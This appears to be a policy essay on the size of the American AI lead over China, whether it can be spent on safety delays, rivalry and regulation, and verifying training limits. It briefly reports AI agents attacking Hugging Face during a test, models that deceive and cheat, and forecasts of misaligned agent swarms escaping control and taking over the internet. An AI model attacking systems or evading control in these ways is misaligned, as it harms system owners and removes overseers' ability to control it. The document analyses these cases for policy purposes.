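The companies do not publish comparable figures for the money, staff and computing power they devote to making models safe instead of more capable, or for the delays they accept to do so. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain on capability work and how many it will hire to replace those who moved. Computing power matters at least as much, and outsiders cannot easily check promises about it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the research team never received it.

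The July index grades policies, disclosure and other practices, so it can't fill this gap. A useful record would give each company's yearly spending on safety and on capability, under definitions that an outside auditor had checked. The definitions would need care because much safety work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and protecting its weights keeps them from criminals and competitors. A company could therefore report rising safety spending while doing only what it would have done anyway for commercial reasons.

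## How large is the American lead, and can it be spent on safety?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some advocates of a democratic lead want American developers to use part of that time to make AI safer. How much they could use depends on the true size of the gap and on what Chinese developers would do while the Americans slowed down.

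### What each estimate measures

Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. That gap is 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so on this index China was probably only about four months behind in early 2026. This is an inference, because some American developers publish weights and some Chinese ones don't.

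Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure. According to NDTV, it found that models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, which suggests that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had grown slightly since October 2025.

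The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement, since developers can tune their models to well-known public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months, which is also what the US government's CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But CAISI's figure is open to two readings, according to a commenter in the online thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. DeepSeek may do worse on unfamiliar tests, or American models may do best on tests that only the US government can run.

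Estimates of the lead also depend on how researchers measure it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date when a closed model first reached the same score. By that method GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Models also come out at irregular intervals, so the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and then grows until the next one. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's releases and measure the distance between the curves.

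All these methods date models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei gave a wider range in November, putting the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

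| Source | What it compares | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American scores on dozens of tests | About 6.5 |
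| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| ChinaTalk | As Epoch, plus an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 |
| Amodei | Chinese and American models in general | 6 to 12 |
| Anthropic | A forecast for 2028 if Washington tightens its policies | 12 to 24 |

Most of this evidence is consistent with a gap of about half a year between released models. The lead of 12 to 24 months does not exist yet, so nobody can use it for safety.

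### A delay no longer than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains why he came to favour slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI might behave. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

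He also sets a limit. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes this passage along with his conclusion that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room". If Chinese developers carry on at their present speed, the limit is simple:

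longest total delay = lead − margin the leader wants to keep

Slowing down gradually does not change the total delay the lead allows. With a seven-month lead and none of it kept as a margin, American developers could work at half speed for 14 months before China drew level. By then they would be seven months behind their original schedule.

The table shows how much of various leads a six-week delay, such as Anthropic's, would use.

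| Lead | Share used by six weeks |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 7 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 12% |
| 24 months | 6% |

For Amodei's range of six to 12 months, a six-week delay would therefore use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead. But these figures assume that every leading American developer waits. If OpenAI or Google is level with Anthropic and continues, Anthropic's delay doesn't shorten the American lead, because the best American model still arrives on time, but Anthropic loses ground to its American rivals. Constantin quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for that reason, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI. This is why Amodei wants American companies to slow down together, with an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits.

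Even a joint delay might not be long enough. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, a lead of six to 12 months is too short for a two-year delay, and allows a one-year delay only if China ends up level. He would need a larger lead, or China would have to slow down too.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The country could do both if chip controls and protection against copying slowed Chinese developers more than its own slowdown held back American ones. But those measures would have to work very well throughout the slowdown.

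### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The rule that a delay cannot exceed the lead assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not learn from American models and methods. They distill American models, use ideas that American developers have already tested, and can buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old.

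These estimates give rough limits on how long American developers could stop altogether before losing their lead. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, they would catch up in about seven months. If they progressed only as fast as they would have alone, and had gained nothing lasting from past copying, they would take 13 or 14 months. The answer is probably in between, since they would keep what they had learned but would have no newer American models to copy.

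The effect also depends on the kind of delay. American developers might finish their models on schedule but hold each one back for six more months of testing before release. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from six months later, so the real gap might barely change. ChinaTalk notes that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. The delay would give outsiders time to prepare for misuse, but would do less about AI that escapes control before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

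Limiting the computing power that goes into research would slow capabilities directly. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute costs less time than it might seem. According to ChinaTalk, the 13-month lead expected from compute alone assumes that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much of it as Chinese ones. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so:

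lead from each doubling ≈ 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

American developers who gave up half their compute would therefore fall back about three months. Other estimates imply a longer delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or about 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. On that estimate, halving compute could eliminate the whole lead.

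Ordinary safety rules would delay developers far less than pacing would. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports the same essay's estimate that such rules would add at most 1% to 2% to training costs. If a developer lost 2% of its compute as a result, the two estimates above imply a delay of three to six days. Waiting for test results would take longer, but most arguments about losing to China do not apply to a rule that causes a delay of less than a week.

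*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought paper, argues that the United States should measure its lead in compute instead of months. Parrack estimates that the country has nine times as much compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, the American developer could match the Chinese developer's speed with under a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

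If American research were 1.9 times as fast, though, the gap would grow by nearly six months a year unless something offset it. It has not grown steadily like that, probably because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. Parrack accepts that thieves could wipe out an American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and wants developers to use some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security. If better security also kept Chinese developers from learning from American models, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese development.

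### A month now or a month later

A month of lead may be worth more later if AI speeds up AI research. METR measured a pace of progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times the earlier one. At that pace, a seven-month lead contains as much progress as 13 months used to. A company that delays for a month therefore gives up more capability than before, and may be less willing to delay. But safety researchers might also achieve more in that month, because they can study more capable models and use AI to help with their work.

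This could be a reason to save the lead until models are close to the dangerous level. But a rival might steal the models in the meantime, or the developer might misjudge when models will reach that level. Amodei's forecast also leaves little time to save the lead. He warned in September 2026 that a misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is for 2028. If both forecasts are right, widening the lead first and spending it on safety afterwards would come too late to address the danger that prompted his essay.

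### How far ahead is far enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". In that case, "get ahead first" can be an argument against slowing down, no matter how large the lead becomes.

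In a December 2026 essay, she argues that a better measurement might not settle the matter, because people who worry about China often accept that its models are behind but expect it to catch up because of its engineers, electricity or data. She thinks these advantages are weaker than they look. For example, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for missing chips and memory.

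Qian's diagnosis of anxiety is hard to test, but her practical objection is sound. Amodei's rule doesn't determine how long a delay is acceptable until someone chooses how much of the lead to keep, and an advocate who never specifies that amount can always say the lead is still too small. If the lead is seven months, keeping six allows a delay of one month, and keeping two allows a delay of five.

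Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. This order makes sense if a close race would make officials and companies too afraid to show any restraint. But it also requires them to change course once they are ahead, when slowing down would mean giving up an advantage they had worked for. Buchanan's plan would be more convincing if a law passed beforehand required the change once the lead reached a set size.

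Others think no lead is large enough. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He argues that Amodei's plan threatens both, the first because nobody can inspect or recall an open model once it has spread. He considers China already ahead in open models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. But downloads measure popularity, and a slower closed frontier would not obviously increase them. Leavy's fear about superintelligence is more serious, since even a small delay could matter if the first country to get there gained a permanent advantage. Still, China would arrive first only if the delay were longer than the American lead.

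Delays for safety also have to be compared with the setbacks that happen without them. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might lose little time overall, though nobody has shown that it would.

A rule could also depend on the level of danger instead of the size of the lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that if pacing becomes necessary, it should begin when automated AI research crosses a threshold likely to pose severe risks. That would answer Qian's objection, because the threshold would not move whenever China improved. But officials would still have to decide whether to follow the rule if China were close behind.

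### What happened when the lead was larger

The American lead seems to have been larger in 2023 than in 2026. Scientific American reports that in 2023 the best Chinese models scored nearly 20 percentage points below the best American one on a common test, a gap that had largely disappeared by 2025. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading American developer announced such a pause.

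This is some evidence against the idea that a larger lead brings more caution, but there was also less to be cautious about. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, a sensible leader might have saved its lead for later. The US government didn't use the time to slow developers down either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but he didn't limit how fast they could move. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before DeepSeek's success had persuaded many people that China was catching up, so the change of president explains that decision better than any change in the lead.

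Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead, but Kumari reports that he treated this as a reason to protect the lead rather than give up some of it for safety. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Yet 80,000 Hours reports that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, so officials who cite China as a reason not to slow down have not always supported limits on chip sales.

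When American developers did pause training in the summer of 2026, after their agents' break-ins, the lead was no larger than usual.

The best evidence that developers can be more cautious when they have a lead comes from a single company, OpenAI. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not release it until March 2023. By 2025, when competitors were much closer, it had cut testing time from months to days, though automated tests may explain part of the reduction. But the competitors its staff worried about were mostly American, so a wider gap between the United States and China might not have given the testers more time.

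## How does rivalry between states affect safety rules and agreements?

American officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI, but it is rarely clear that this was the deciding reason. Several states and the European Union have passed safety laws anyway. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, though by the end of November they had published no limits on what either country may build.

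### Competition as a reason not to regulate

As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on face recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A few years later, at one of the Senate hearings on AI oversight that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, warned against adopting the kind of regulations China has. Opponents of regulation have thus presented China both as a competitor that American rules would help and as an example of overregulation.

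The Trump administration made the argument official policy. Three days after revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July 2025 the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan proposed cutting regulation and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Members of Congress made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a statement from a congressional hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

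But the reason a politician gives for a decision may not be its cause. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That passage did not mention China. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if China had no AI industry. *Winning the Race* also cited national security as a reason for some safety work, including government tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

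Supporters of overriding state AI laws have said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down while China caught up. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to want such measures, since a single weak national law costs less to follow than many state ones. The Senate vote also suggests that the China argument has limits, although it has been more effective in Congress as a reason to limit chip sales.

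The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave companies until August 2028 to comply with the rules for AI built into regulated products. European officials wanted to make their companies more competitive, but the technical standards needed for compliance were also late. The delay had little effect on frontier developers, because the separate rules for general-purpose models stayed in force.

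Trump refused to slow down AI development in September 2026. He said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later he announced guardrails with China, although the competition had not eased.

### The rules that passed anyway

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation, such as ignoring their own framework. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that prohibits the use of AI to provide therapy.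 The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

None of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models. Competition may therefore have influenced what the laws contain more than whether they passed, though the evidence is thin. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and he signed the milder law a year later. He said he vetoed the first bill because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but he may also have worried about losing companies to other states.

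The White House Accord is weaker than any of these laws. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so he evidently did not think that checks the companies had agreed to would make America lose the race with China. Fear of China is a poor reason for making the accord voluntary, because a law requiring the same audits of every American developer would put none of them at a disadvantage to another, and an audit costs little compared with training a frontier model.

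### Who promoted the story of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, and three co-authors studied how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. They traced the idea through newspaper advertisements, company white papers, congressional testimony and government reports. One co-author described the findings in Transformer before the paper appeared.

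One account dates American fears of losing to China from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence contractors then cited competition with China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and two of the companies that had pressed for more, Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". According to The Wire China, companies have also cited competition with China when asking for new power plants, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

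The co-author also criticises people who wanted tighter controls. The funder Open Philanthropy supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's chip policy. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name, is its own main funder.

This kind of research is good at showing who promoted an idea and what they stood to gain, but it can't show how much the idea changed policy, because officials may have reached the same view from intelligence reports or from China's own announcements. Biden's officials used the story of a race to justify export controls, while Trump's used it to justify deregulation, which suggests that the story does not determine what a government does.

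Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the story of a race misdescribes what China is trying to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the story began as a fiction because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says the real race to human-level AI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Chan partly agreed in his testimony to Congress. He said that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are running several AI races, including one to make models more efficient.

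Some argue that the rivalry between the US and China is real, regardless of who profits from describing it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing that China wants American chips because AI is changing how countries fight and govern, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the same hearing that "we are in a race". Their evidence supports a broad rivalry over military and economic power better than it supports a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, because a Chinese government that wanted only better factories and weapons would still want the chips.

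The difference matters for safety because people who believe in a sprint will see little point in proposing limits. Even a false belief in a sprint could cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the belief spreads, even if it isn't racing now. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report a similar criticism that the idea encourages the military build-up it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account could therefore have been right about 2023 and become less accurate since. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down in July 2026, while more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies were asking Washington to help pace the industry.

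### Does a lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic argues that the United States should talk to China about AI safety, but that such talks work best when the United States has a large lead. A government that is far behind has more to gain from a deal and less hope of winning without one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are true, China cannot safely let the United States finish first, so a race makes war more likely. Racing also leaves less time to learn to control the technology. And if the United States won, whoever ran the project would hold enough power to threaten American democracy.

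Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning the race and would race only out of fear that the other will. Other people describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it knew the other would hold back. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each government and a race is worth 4, while a government that holds back alone gets 0. In a trust dilemma, racing against a restrained rival is worth less than mutual restraint, say 8. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

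10p ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 67%

If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint would never be the better choice. Monitoring helps in a trust dilemma because it raises p, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties.

A lead changes what each side expects to get from a race. If the race is now worth 7 to the leader and 2 to the follower, the follower will hold back when it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to do the same, but the leader needs to be at least 78% sure that the follower will hold back. Anthropic is right that a lead can make China more willing to agree, but it also makes the United States need more assurance that China will hold back.

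The follower may also be able to sabotage the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, predicts that a country on the verge of dominance would face attacks ranging from covert hacking that ruins training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and expect the threat of it to discourage any country from seeking dominance. Schmidt's national commission had earlier urged the United States to stay well ahead of China, and Wang published his advertisement about winning the AI war only weeks before the paper.

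This deterrence is less reliable than nuclear deterrence. Each government would have to know how close the other was to a decisive advantage, which researchers struggle to measure even with access to a company's models. Sabotage might fail if the developer had copies of its model elsewhere, or it might lead to war. But if Hendrycks and his co-authors are even partly right, negotiating from a large lead is risky. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that as American controls tighten, China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

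Chinese critics have called pacing a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's plan gives that criticism some basis, since it combines an American slowdown with measures to keep China behind. Beijing has little reason to join talks meant to preserve its disadvantage, unless it fears uncontrolled AI more than falling behind.

The nuclear precedent does not support negotiating from a large lead either. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of them. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have left the American arsenal in place until inspections were working. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly lasted four years. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. By then satellites let each side count the other's missile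 silos, so better monitoring may have mattered as much as parity.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

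On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump with a hug when he arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November. At their meeting the next day, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

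Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. They put nothing in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower, but it appeared in a published White House statement.

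Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These events fit parts of both theories. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing wants to stay on good terms with Trump to stop further export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If so, American pressure did not drive China away and may have encouraged it to cooperate. This supports Anthropic's view up to a point, but China's promises so far require little of it. It has not publicly accepted any limit on how fast its developers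 move, on the release of open-weight models or on surveillance of its own people.

The talks also began while the American lead was only about half a year, far short of the advantage Anthropic considers ideal. A shared danger may explain the talks better. The September agreement came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by November Trump faced growing technology outages at home, which led him to replace the White House cyber director. The lead can hardly have changed enough in those two months to explain why he dropped his reluctance about guardrails.

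Neither government has treated cooperation as a reason to compete less. Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview where he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Measures that need little trust

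Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think the US and Chinese governments are in a prisoner's dilemma over the speed of AI development but can still cooperate on narrower problems (*The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Both countries want AI-enabled cyberattacks contained before they spread through shared software and supply chains, and the United States does not have to trust China or share its models to want this.

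An incident channel serves that purpose. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by American intelligence. A call from Washington within hours, explaining how to recognise and block the agents, would benefit both countries. China would still have to consider whether the Americans were passing off a real attack as an accident, so technical records that Chinese experts could check would make the explanation more convincing.

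The channel depends on companies reporting incidents quickly and honestly. OpenAI says it took about a week to find that its agents had probably carried out the July attack. Zhang and Du also point out that a company that reports a failure makes others safer but bears the burden itself, and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. A useful channel would therefore need a shared definition of an incident, deadlines, and domestic laws that require companies to report to their governments. California and New York already require such reports, though to state officials.

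Exchanging test methods also takes little trust, because each government can try a method on its own models and keep the results private. If a model's weights are public, a rival country's testers can test it without permission, as American and British testers did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Governments would have to leave out some details when they share methods, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid could also help someone attack one.

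The military understanding is harder to check. A foreign observer cannot tell from a drone's flight whether a person approved its target, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Each government has its own reason to keep commanders in charge, because a machine's mistake could start a war. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a person's approval slows decisions.

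### How could anyone verify a limit on training?

To verify a limit on frontier training, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips a country has, what those chips are computing, and whether any are hidden. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the results match the snapshots. They would also track chips from the factory to prevent developers from using undeclared ones.

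The largest training runs are difficult to hide. A run as large as the biggest in 2025 would need this many H100 chips to finish in six months at 40% of their peak speed:

chips = (5 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 79,000

Including servers and cooling, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need around 110 megawatts. Satellite images can show buildings and power equipment on that scale. A run one hundredth of the size would need about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. As developers find more efficient methods, dangerous models may need less computing power, so inspectors would have to watch smaller sites.

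American chip controls could make it easier or harder for inspectors to count chips under an agreement. Tracking chips to prevent smuggling would help with the count. But an export ban also gives Chinese companies a reason to conceal the chips they have, and a government might not declare smuggled chips even if it wanted an agreement.

Both governments would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chip might contain a "back door" for tracking or disabling it. The US government would have similar doubts about monitoring built into Huawei's chips. The two countries would probably need simple devices that experts from both could take apart, and rules that let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model.
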